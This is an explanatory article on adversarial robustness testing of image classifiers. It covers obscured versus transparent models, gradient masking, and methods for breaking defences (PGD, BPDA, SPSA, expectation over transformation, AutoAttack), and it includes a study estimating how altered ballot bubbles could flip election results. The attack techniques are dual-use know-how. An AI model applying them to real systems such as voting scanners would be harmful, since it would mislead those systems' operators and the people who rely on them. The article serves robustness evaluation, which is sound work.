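# Detecting Models That Hide Their Weaknesses from Attacks, and Designing Models That Can Be Tested

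## What does it mean for a model to hide its weaknesses from an attack?

Adversarial testing measures how a machine-learning model performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An evaluator takes a set of images, runs an algorithm that searches for small changes that would make the model misclassify each one, and reports how many images the model still gets right. A high score can mean that the model resists such changes or that the algorithm failed to find ones that exist, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

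*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formally defines this problem. It calls a model obscured if the attack used to test it misses many of its weaknesses, and transparent if some efficient attack finds most of them. "Hiding" doesn't imply intent here, since a model can be obscured by a rounding operation or a random resizing step that its designers added in good faith.

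### Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier receives an image as a list of pixel brightness values. It computes a score, called a logit, for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 1.9 for cat, 1.7 for dog and 0.5 for ship become probabilities of about 48%, 40% and 12%.

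The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one input. Training usually uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category (0.73 in the example, if the picture shows a cat). Evaluators often use the cruder 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number used to calculate the loss, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's internal weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the picture and raise the loss.

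An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced them with a single calculation, shifting every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This imperceptible change altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. Another type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

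The "stated limits" are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how far the input may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. The most common rule caps the change to each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten categories, the usual cap is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The budget is meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, so the original label stays correct. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule matches real attackers poorly, but they defend it because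 it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Threat models also differ in the attacker's access. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its weights and any added defence. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. White-box access permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, and most evaluations of defences assume it. The main result is usually robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack, though people often quote the figure without mentioning the attack.

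### How the standard attack searches

The method of Goodfellow and his co-authors takes one step along the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for finding the best possible change, and notes that several smaller steps work better. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes those smaller steps and keeps the image inside the budget throughout.

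Uesato and colleagues state the attacker's goal in terms of a margin, written J: the logit of the correct category minus the highest logit among the others. The margin is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong, so the attacker wants to make it as small as possible. Each step computes

new x = Π( x − α ∇J(x) )

where x is the current image, ∇J is the gradient of the margin, α sets the size of the step, and Π is the projection, which moves an image that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed point. The minus sign is essential. The update formula printed by Uesato and colleagues has a plus, which would push the image towards the correct answer, although the pseudocode for another attack in the same paper subtracts as it should. Other papers write the step with a legitimate plus because they maximise a loss instead of minimising a margin. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues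 (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, do this, and they use only the sign of the gradient, so that every pixel moves by the same amount.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model computes

cat = 3x₁ + x₂, dog = x₁ + 3x₂, ship = 0.5.

The logits are 1.9, 1.7 and 0.5, as in the softmax example, and the answer "cat" is correct. The margin is cat minus dog, or 2x₁ − 2x₂, which equals 0.20. Its gradient is (2, −2): the margin grows with the first pixel and shrinks with the second. Let the budget be 0.06 per pixel and α be 0.02. The first step gives

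(0.50 − 0.02 × 2, 0.40 + 0.02 × 2) = (0.46, 0.44).

Both pixels have now moved by 0.04, which is within the budget, and the margin has fallen to 0.04. The second step would move the image to (0.42, 0.48), a total change of 0.08 in each pixel. This exceeds the budget, so the projection moves the image back to (0.44, 0.46). The margin there is −0.04, and the model classifies the image as "dog". A first step with the wrong sign would have raised the margin from 0.20 to 0.36.

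The toy model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and PGD can get stuck where no small step increases the loss, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. Evaluators therefore often run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that their search might have missed isolated points with higher loss.

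A small change to the toy model can also make PGD fail completely. Suppose a designer adds a step that rounds each pixel to one decimal place before the model computes its logits. The image (0.44, 0.46) now becomes (0.4, 0.5), and the logits are 1.7 for cat and 1.9 for dog, so it is still an adversarial example. But rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel of the original image, so the gradient there is zero and PGD started from that image never moves. An evaluator who ran only this attack would record the original image as safe.

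### Adversarial risk, surrogate risk and obscurity

Three quantities turn this failure into something measurable. Adversarial risk is the average loss at the worst allowed version of each input:

L = average over inputs of [ the highest loss at any x′ within ε of x ].

Surrogate risk is the average loss at the inputs that one particular attack f finds:

L̂(f) = average over inputs of [ the loss at f(x) ].

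Obscurity is the difference between them:

Obscurity to f = L − L̂(f).

A model is obscured only relative to a particular attack. The rounding model is obscured to PGD, but it would not be obscured to an attack that tried finite changes large enough to cross a rounding threshold.

Uesato and colleagues chose adversarial risk as a proxy for the worst loss on any input the model could meet. Finding that worst loss would mean searching all possible images, with no way to know the right label for most of them. Adversarial risk limits the search to labelled images with changes small enough that the label still applies. It can only underestimate the worst loss over all inputs, but evaluators can make progress on measuring it.

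Computing the exact share of inputs on which a model withstands every allowed change is NP-hard for common budgets, even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). This means that no known method stays feasible as networks grow, so evaluators report surrogate risk or the corresponding robust accuracy instead.

Surrogate risk can underestimate adversarial risk but never overestimate it. For each image, the attack returns one allowed version, and the loss at that version is at most the highest loss any allowed version can produce. The same is true of the averages over all images, so L̂(f) never exceeds L. By contrast, the error rate on a random sample of unaltered images may be too high or too low, but it is right on average, and a larger sample tends to bring it closer to the true rate. Running the same attack on more images gives a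 more precise value for the surrogate risk but leaves the gap between surrogate and adversarial risk unchanged, because the attack misses the same kinds of example on the new images.

Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly, so worst-case testing needs an attack, and the result depends heavily on the quality of that attack.

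Although nobody can compute obscurity directly, a second attack g can put a floor under it. The surrogate risk for g is also no greater than L, and therefore

Obscurity to f ≥ L̂(g) − L̂(f).

Suppose a model still classifies 75 of 100 images correctly after a first attack, so the surrogate risk is 25%. A stronger attack with the same budget leaves only 10 correct, which gives a surrogate risk of 90%. The adversarial risk on these images is then at least 90%, and the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points. The obscurity is at most 75 points because the risk cannot exceed 100%. Uesato and colleagues found a gap of about this size in PixelDefend, a published defence that cleans up images before classifying them.

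An evaluator can sometimes tighten the bound by combining the results of both attacks. If the weaker attack succeeded on 4 of the 10 images that survived the stronger one, only 6 images survived both, and the lower bound rises to 69 points. g does not have to be clever or principled, because any altered image that stays within the budget and produces a wrong answer counts.

Attacks can prove that a model is obscured, but they can't prove that it isn't. If a second attack finds nothing new, the lower bound on obscurity is zero, but the true amount could be anything, because both attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. Only a certificate, which guarantees that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given input, puts an upper bound on the risk.

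### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Researchers noticed the problem before they could measure it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored image and so has no gradient for an attacker to follow. They argued that such defences leave the weakness in place, and supported this with an attack that needs no gradient from the target. The attacker uses the target to label some inputs, trains a substitute model on those labels, computes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target. After 800 queries, the attack caused a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96.19% of the altered images, and one hosted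 by Google 88.94%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built, rather than masking that a network learns in training. The paper examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no certificates, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Uesato and colleagues were finishing a paper with similar conclusions when it appeared. In a conference talk later that year, Athalye and colleagues credited Uesato's group with the point that there is a true robustness, defined against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which evaluators can only approximate.

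Gradient masking is a property of the model's gradients, and it is one cause of obscurity, the gap in measured risk. Obscurity can also arise with attacks that do not use the defended model's gradients. For example, a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on one model and then tries them on another, can miss most of the second model's weaknesses because the two models differ.

### Transparent models

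Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack leaves little obscurity. They don't define "efficient" or "little" numerically, so transparency is a matter of degree. It is also distinct from robustness, as three invented models illustrate. The last column gives a difference in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages of images that the model classifies correctly.

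| Model | After PGD | Under the worst allowed changes | Obscurity to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Obscured | 72 | 5 | 67 |

The undefended model offers no protection against an attacker, but PGD finds all of its weaknesses. The robust model also hides little, because it has few adversarial examples to hide. The obscured model is the problem, because it hides its weaknesses from PGD. An evaluator who has run only PGD sees just the first column of figures and has no grounds for preferring the robust model to the obscured one.

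Researchers make this worse when they keep only the designs that score well against a fixed attack, because defeating the attack is often easier than removing the adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues suspected that many published defences came about in this way.

One reason they give for aiming for transparent models is that, without them, researchers lack the tools to estimate the true adversarial risk, and a high score may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Another is that in some uses a single catastrophic error is unacceptable, so the people responsible need to learn before release whether the model can make one. If no efficient search can find the failure, those people will learn of it only when it happens.

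The remaining reason is that a model that only gradient-free attacks can break currently takes too much computation to improve through adversarial training. This method finds adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner one is to find the change to an image that raises the loss most, and the outer one is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Because the weights keep changing, the inner search has to run repeatedly on fresh batches of images, so it has to be fast. Gradient-free attacks, which estimate a direction by trying random changes, are orders of magnitude less efficient than attacks that use gradients, according to Uesato and colleagues. This matters only as far as adversarial training works, but Uesato and colleagues judged it to be one of the few methods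 that lower true adversarial risk.

The claim that a weakness nobody can find does no harm is hard to defend as a general policy. The failure of one attack is little evidence that the next will fail. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about its design except a replaceable secret such as a key. Athalye and colleagues add that extra effort for the attacker is no substitute for robustness, since a model is just as vulnerable if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. The claim has some merit against attackers with limited access, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge real progress in defending against black-box attacks.

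Here, a transparent model is one whose weaknesses a standard attack can find, whereas Kerckhoffs' principle is about the openness of a design. Someone can download an obscured model, read its code and still fail to find its adversarial examples with a standard attack. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, four had complete public source code at the time, and three of those relied on obfuscated gradients. A company can also keep a transparent model secret, in which case its own staff can find the weaknesses but outsiders perhaps cannot.

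Obscurity measures only how well another algorithm can identify the inputs on which a model fails. Transparency in this sense also differs from interpretability, which is whether a person can understand how a model reaches its answers. Researchers often judge interpretability qualitatively. A network of many millions of weights may be transparent even if no human can explain it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

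Because measured robustness depends on the attack, researchers have tried to standardise the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square, searches at random, using the model's output scores but no gradients. As in the pooling described above, an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. They present AutoAttack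 as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched the same year, is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and also records any lower figure from another attack. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. By July 2026 it covered 186 models in four categories, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The top entry for CIFAR-10, with the usual cap of 8 on the change to each pixel value, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% after AutoAttack. The model's true robust accuracy on the same test images cannot be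 higher than 75.28% and may be lower.

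## How do a model's weaknesses become hidden?

An attack usually misses adversarial examples either because the gradient gives it no useful direction or because it searches a different model from the one in use. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways a gradient can be useless: it can be too small, point the wrong way or be too noisy, or the loss surface can curve too sharply for a step to follow. Designers can cause any of these problems unintentionally.

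Most of the measured cases date from early 2018, when Uesato's group and Athalye's group separately attacked defences from the previous few months. Those defences are now obsolete, but between 2020 and 2026 researchers found the same mechanisms in newer designs and in ordinary classifiers with no defence.

### Steps with no usable gradient

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, converts each block into a set of frequencies and rounds their strengths. In 2017 Guo and colleagues proposed applying transformations such as JPEG to every image before classifying it, hoping to erase an attacker's changes. They tested this with transfer attacks computed on the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The classifier got 15% of the altered images right with JPEG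 and none without it. PGD cannot attack the defended model directly, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

Athalye and colleagues got round this obstacle with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a model: the forward pass calculates the output from the image, and the backward pass works back through the same steps, multiplying their derivatives together. BPDA keeps the real step in the forward pass and puts a smooth substitute in its place in the backward pass. Suppose g is the preprocessing step, f is the classifier, and g(x) stays close to x. The simplest substitute is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

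∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

In the toy model that rounds each pixel to one decimal place, the image is (0.50, 0.40), the budget is 0.06 per pixel and α is 0.02. The margin of cat over dog is 0.20, and BPDA's backward pass, which skips the rounding, gives the gradient (2, −2). The first step moves the image to (0.46, 0.44), which still rounds to (0.5, 0.4), so the margin stays at 0.20. Ordinary PGD would still have a gradient of zero, but BPDA gives (2, −2) again. After projection, the second step reaches (0.44, 0.46), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5). The margin is now −0.20, and the model classifies the image as a dog.

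The real step has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. Using BPDA, with averaging for the transformations that are also random, they reduced the accuracy of Guo's strongest defence from over 60% to 0%.

BPDA can also use functions other than the identity as substitutes in the backward pass. Thermometer encoding, another defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues, who proposed it, attacked it with a method built for such discrete codes and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same perturbation budget. Buckman and colleagues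 had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA cut this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. This is probably because the model had trained only on examples that the weaker attack could find, so gradient masking had undermined both the training and the evaluation.

BPDA can itself be too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image. BaRT's original evaluation used BPDA, with a small network trained to imitate each transformation. Under that kind of attack, the rebuilt defence had 52% accuracy on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 36% when the attack treated every transformation as the identity in the backward pass, and to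 25% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed and imitations only for the rest.

Some of the imitations were poor. Each output pixel of the imitating network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, but cropping a 224-pixel-wide image can move its contents much further. An attack passes through several transformations in a row, so one bad imitation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

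Some networks have no usable gradient because of their basic design. In a spiking neural network, each unit either fires a pulse or stays silent, and this step has no useful derivative. Developers train such networks with a substitute, called a surrogate gradient, and many evaluators then use the same one to attack them. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), such attacks can be ineffective and make a network seem more secure than it is. Trying several surrogate gradients until one works makes the attack much stronger.

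Compression methods can differ in how much they hide weaknesses. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG and several learned compression networks with white-box PGD and attacks tailored to each design. At an attack budget of 8, an ImageNet classifier had 0.24% accuracy with JPEG and 8.6% with a compression network called CRDR. Accuracy rose to 21.2% when CRDR was set to produce more realistic pictures, which it does by inventing plausible detail such as leaf texture. Realistic compression still resisted attacks better when the researchers replaced the network's gradients with those of a trained imitation, so they concluded that gradient masking did not explain its advantage.

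That conclusion may be right about the advantage of realism, but it is less reliable about how much robustness remains. Their attacks took ten steps by default, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, continuing until the attack converged. Doubling the attack budget from 8 to 16 also reduced the more realistic version of CRDR to 8%.

### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reduced the JPEG defence to 0% without using any gradient from the model. Their tool was simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992. It estimates a direction by comparing pairs of slightly altered images. Each step works as follows:

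1. Draw n random directions v, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel.
2. For each direction, calculate the margin J at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is the size of the trial change, and compute g = v × [J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)] / 2δ.
3. Average the n values of g, subtract α times the average from the image, and project the result back into the budget.

In the toy rounding model, suppose δ is 0.06, n is 2, and the two directions are (−1, +1) and (+1, +1). For the first direction, the trial images are (0.44, 0.46) and (0.56, 0.34), which round to (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3) and have margins of −0.20 and 0.60. Dividing the difference, −0.80, by 0.12 gives −6.67, and multiplying by the direction gives g = (6.67, −6.67). For the second direction, both trial images have a margin of 0.20, so g is (0, 0). The average of the two g values is (3.33, −3.33). If α is 0.02, the step moves the image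 to about (0.433, 0.467), and projection brings it back to (0.44, 0.46), which the model classifies as "dog".

If δ is too small, such as 0.01, every trial image rounds back to (0.5, 0.4), and the estimated gradient is zero, just like the exact one. The example is unrealistically easy because one of the trial images already fools the model. A typical ImageNet input contains over 150,000 numbers, and a random change to all of them rarely affects the model's output much.

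The attack therefore needs far more computation than PGD, which needs one forward and one backward pass per step. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps. Each direction requires two runs of the model, so the attack can need about 1.6 million runs for a single image, although it often finished in fewer than ten steps.

Any model can look robust if the attack uses too little computation. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with SPSA, a gradient-free method, for at most 300 steps. The classifier got 29% of images right when the attack used 256 directions per step, 2% with 2,048 directions and 0% with 8,192. ZOO, another gradient-free method, which adjusts individual pixel values, left accuracy at 72% with its smallest setting and 10% with its largest. A failed gradient-free attack is therefore little evidence of robustness until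 the evaluator has shown that the same settings can break an undefended model of similar size.

### Numbers too small to store

Gradients can also disappear because of the limits of computer arithmetic. If a model with two categories gives the right one a logit of 60 and the wrong one a logit of −60, the gap is 120, and softmax gives the wrong category a probability of about e^−120, or 8 × 10^−53. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer stores this probability as zero and the right category's as exactly 1.

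With two categories, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(probability of the wrong category) × ∇(wrong logit − right logit).

The second factor may be informative, but multiplying it by zero removes that information. PGD that uses only the sign of the gradient still works when the gradient is very small. At a gap of 80, the probability is about 2 × 10^−35, but the gradient still has a sign, so every pixel changes by the full amount. At a gap of 120, the sign is zero and the image doesn't change.

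Numerical problems in the gradient calculation can hide a model's weaknesses. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) examined a defence that deliberately pushed a network's units towards their extreme values. The defence appeared robust because of numerical limits in the gradient calculation, and a simple way of stabilising the calculation made the attack work again. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that took the logarithm of its combined predictions and passed the result through softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The paper identifies this unstable sequence of operations as the suspected cause of the defence's gradient problems.

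Saturation can happen even in a model with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task is easy, and the models became extremely confident. When they attacked ResNet-20, a standard network, trained only on clearly filled or blank bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 test images, whereas it was never zero for a much simpler linear classifier.

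A hand calculation for two similar-looking marks shows how the gradient can vanish. The first mark produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong category's probability should have been about 3 × 10^−43, but that is below the range that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision. The calculation returned zero, and the gradient vanished. The second mark produced logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave a probability of about 10^−16 and left a usable gradient. The graphics processors' default number format, which trades precision for speed, can make the problem worse. Starting from a random point does not reliably fix it, because the gradient can vanish again at a later step.

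Mahmood and colleagues fixed this by calculating the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities. AutoAttack already includes a loss of this kind, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin between the correct category and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. A ballot classifier has only two categories, and therefore no third logit, so they dropped the denominator. This leaves the margin J, with its sign reversed because the attack maximises the loss. For logits of 60 and −60, the margin is 120, and its gradient is just as usable as at a margin of 1.

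The table shows ResNet-20's robust accuracy, in per cent, under the two losses. The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and the budgets are on the 0–255 scale. "Ambiguous marks" are artificial images close to the border between filled and blank.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
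| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles only | Modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

The model that had also seen ambiguous marks had no measurable robustness, although it appeared robust under the cross-entropy attack. The other model's gradients were useless, yet the better attack also found no adversarial examples for it at a budget of 8. Masked gradients are therefore a reason to distrust a robustness score, but the score may still be right.

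Mahmood and colleagues calculated that printing an altered blank bubble on every ballot would reverse the result of a race with a 2-point margin, even if the attack succeeded on only 10% of ballots. They assumed that 12% of voters leave the contest blank, and that 30% of voters whose ballots show two marks because of the attack submit them anyway. They tested common classifiers, not the software in any actual voting machine.

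In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep the cross-entropy loss but multiply all the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest. They treat Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. With t = 1, the logits of 60 and −60 become 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the wrong category's probability to 27% and restores the gradient. An earlier version of the method fixed t at 1, and Yu and colleagues derive a value that minimises the worst-case rounding error. They report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, DLR or the margin on three standard image collections. They call floating-point error a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks fail. That may hold for ordinary networks, but rescaling the logits cannot recover a gradient that an earlier step, such as JPEG rounding, has already set to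 zero.

### Randomness

In 2017, Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each image by a random amount and padding it with a random border before classifying it. The gradient an attacker computes for one size and position may differ from the gradient for the next. For an image 299 pixels wide, there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack averaged the predictions over 21 of them, and they dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible".

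At every step of expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws a few random versions of the model, computes the gradient for each and uses the average to change the image, so the attack doesn't need to cover every version. Suppose three draws give the derivative of the margin with respect to one pixel as +5, −4 and +2. The average is +1, so the attacker darkens the pixel to lower the margin. With only the −4 draw, the attacker would have brightened it. Drawing new versions at each step also prevents the altered image from fitting one fixed set of sizes and positions.

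With a budget of 2, Uesato and colleagues measured 36% accuracy on ImageNet under the designers' attack and about 1% when they followed the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used a budget of about 8 and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

They also broke stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network and which its designers had tested with a single gradient step. After fixing a calculation that divided by numbers very close to zero, they averaged ten gradients per step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

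An attack that averages over a defence's randomness can still be weak. Sitawarin and colleagues built the best random-transformation defence they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. Its accuracy on a ten-category subset of ImageNet was 89% on unaltered images, 71% under the usual EOT attack, 85% under AutoAttack combined with EOT, and 6% under their own attack. Their attack changed the loss and the way the steps build on one another, and they attribute its success to less variable gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy only slightly further than ordinary EOT did, to 30% rather than 34%, so a test that is nearly adequate on one set of images may fail badly on another.

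Randomness also seems to add little protection. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a random model classifies an altered image correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it is right N times in a row is p^N. At p = 0.95 and N = 50, this is about 8%. Resubmitting an image to a deterministic model doesn't help the attacker, because the model gives the same answer every time.

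Lucas and colleagues then fixed the random numbers in three defences and attacked the fixed and random versions with PGD. The first defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With five or more copies, its fixed version did about as well as the random one. The second uses a trained model to clean up a noisy image, and its fixed version performed almost identically to the original. The third, which purifies images with a diffusion model, kept about three-quarters of its measured robustness when fixed. The experiment can't show whether the lost quarter came from real protection or only from making the attack's search harder.

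### Long inner computations

Some defences run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image. PixelDefend (Song et al., 2017) uses PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates an image's probability by predicting each pixel from earlier ones. The defence adjusts the image within a set limit to make it more probable, then classifies the result.

A gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10^−10 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows more than 80-million-fold. Either way, it may give the attacker no usable direction. PixelDefend considers an attack through the full procedure impractical for this reason.

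Uesato and colleagues attacked the complete defence with SPSA, which needs only the defence's output. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, their attack reduced accuracy to 10%, compared with 75% under the strongest of the original attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked a separate implementation with BPDA, running the real purification in the forward pass and skipping it in the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 9%.

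The 10% may still be too high. Every SPSA trial has to run PixelDefend's own optimisation, so Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images. They acknowledge that a longer search might have found more adversarial examples. Slow inference itself helps hide a model's weaknesses, because it limits how far an evaluator can search with a given amount of computation. With the same amount of computation, an evaluator will tend to report a higher robust accuracy for a slow model than for an equally weak fast one.

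Reparameterisation avoids the inner loop by searching among images that the loop should leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues tried it on Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits whose generator, G, turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. To classify a picture x, the defence looks for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z) instead. The attacker can search over z directly for an image G(z) that is close to x but misclassified. This requires a gradient through the generator only once. If the defence's own search were perfect, it would find G(z) again and leave the adversarial example unchanged.

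This search succeeded on every image, with changes averaging 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. But Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect and maps these images to different ones, so the examples fail against the defence as built. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. The remaining accuracy seems to depend on errors in the defence's search, which is a weak reason to trust the defence.

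Newer architectures use inner loops in normal operation. A neural ordinary differential equation computes its output with a numerical solver, which may adjust its step sizes for each image. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) presents a network of this kind that resisted PGD without adversarial training, then attributes most of this resistance to the solver. SPSA and an attack by Carlini and Wagner still worked against the network.

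Deep equilibrium models apply one layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) found that adversarial training made these models settle more slowly or not at all, and that ready-made attacks then had to rely on obfuscated gradients. They ran a full white-box test by estimating gradients at intermediate points of the loop. In that test, the models were about as robust as ordinary networks of similar size, so the obfuscated gradients had not hidden an unusually weak design.

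### Attacks on a stand-in

A model can seem robust even when its gradients work perfectly. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to clean an image before classification. Earlier denoisers left small traces of the attack that grew as the image passed through the classifier, so they trained theirs to make the classifier's output on the cleaned image match its output on the original, unattacked image. Their denoiser won the defence competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, where attackers had no access to the defended models.

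Their white-box test was a transfer attack, computed on the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues reproduced this test and found 75% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as without the attack. They then ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget of 2.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, obtained the same 0% with a budget of 4, and could also make the model give any answer they chose for every image. They argue that resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about a defence has little practical value, since a serious attacker would consider that one might be present. Carlini and Wagner originally defined this "oblivious" attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against it.

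An attack on the undefended classifier finds changes that mislead it, and the denoiser has learned to remove such changes. The denoiser still has weaknesses of its own, but the attack doesn't test for them because it targets only the classifier.

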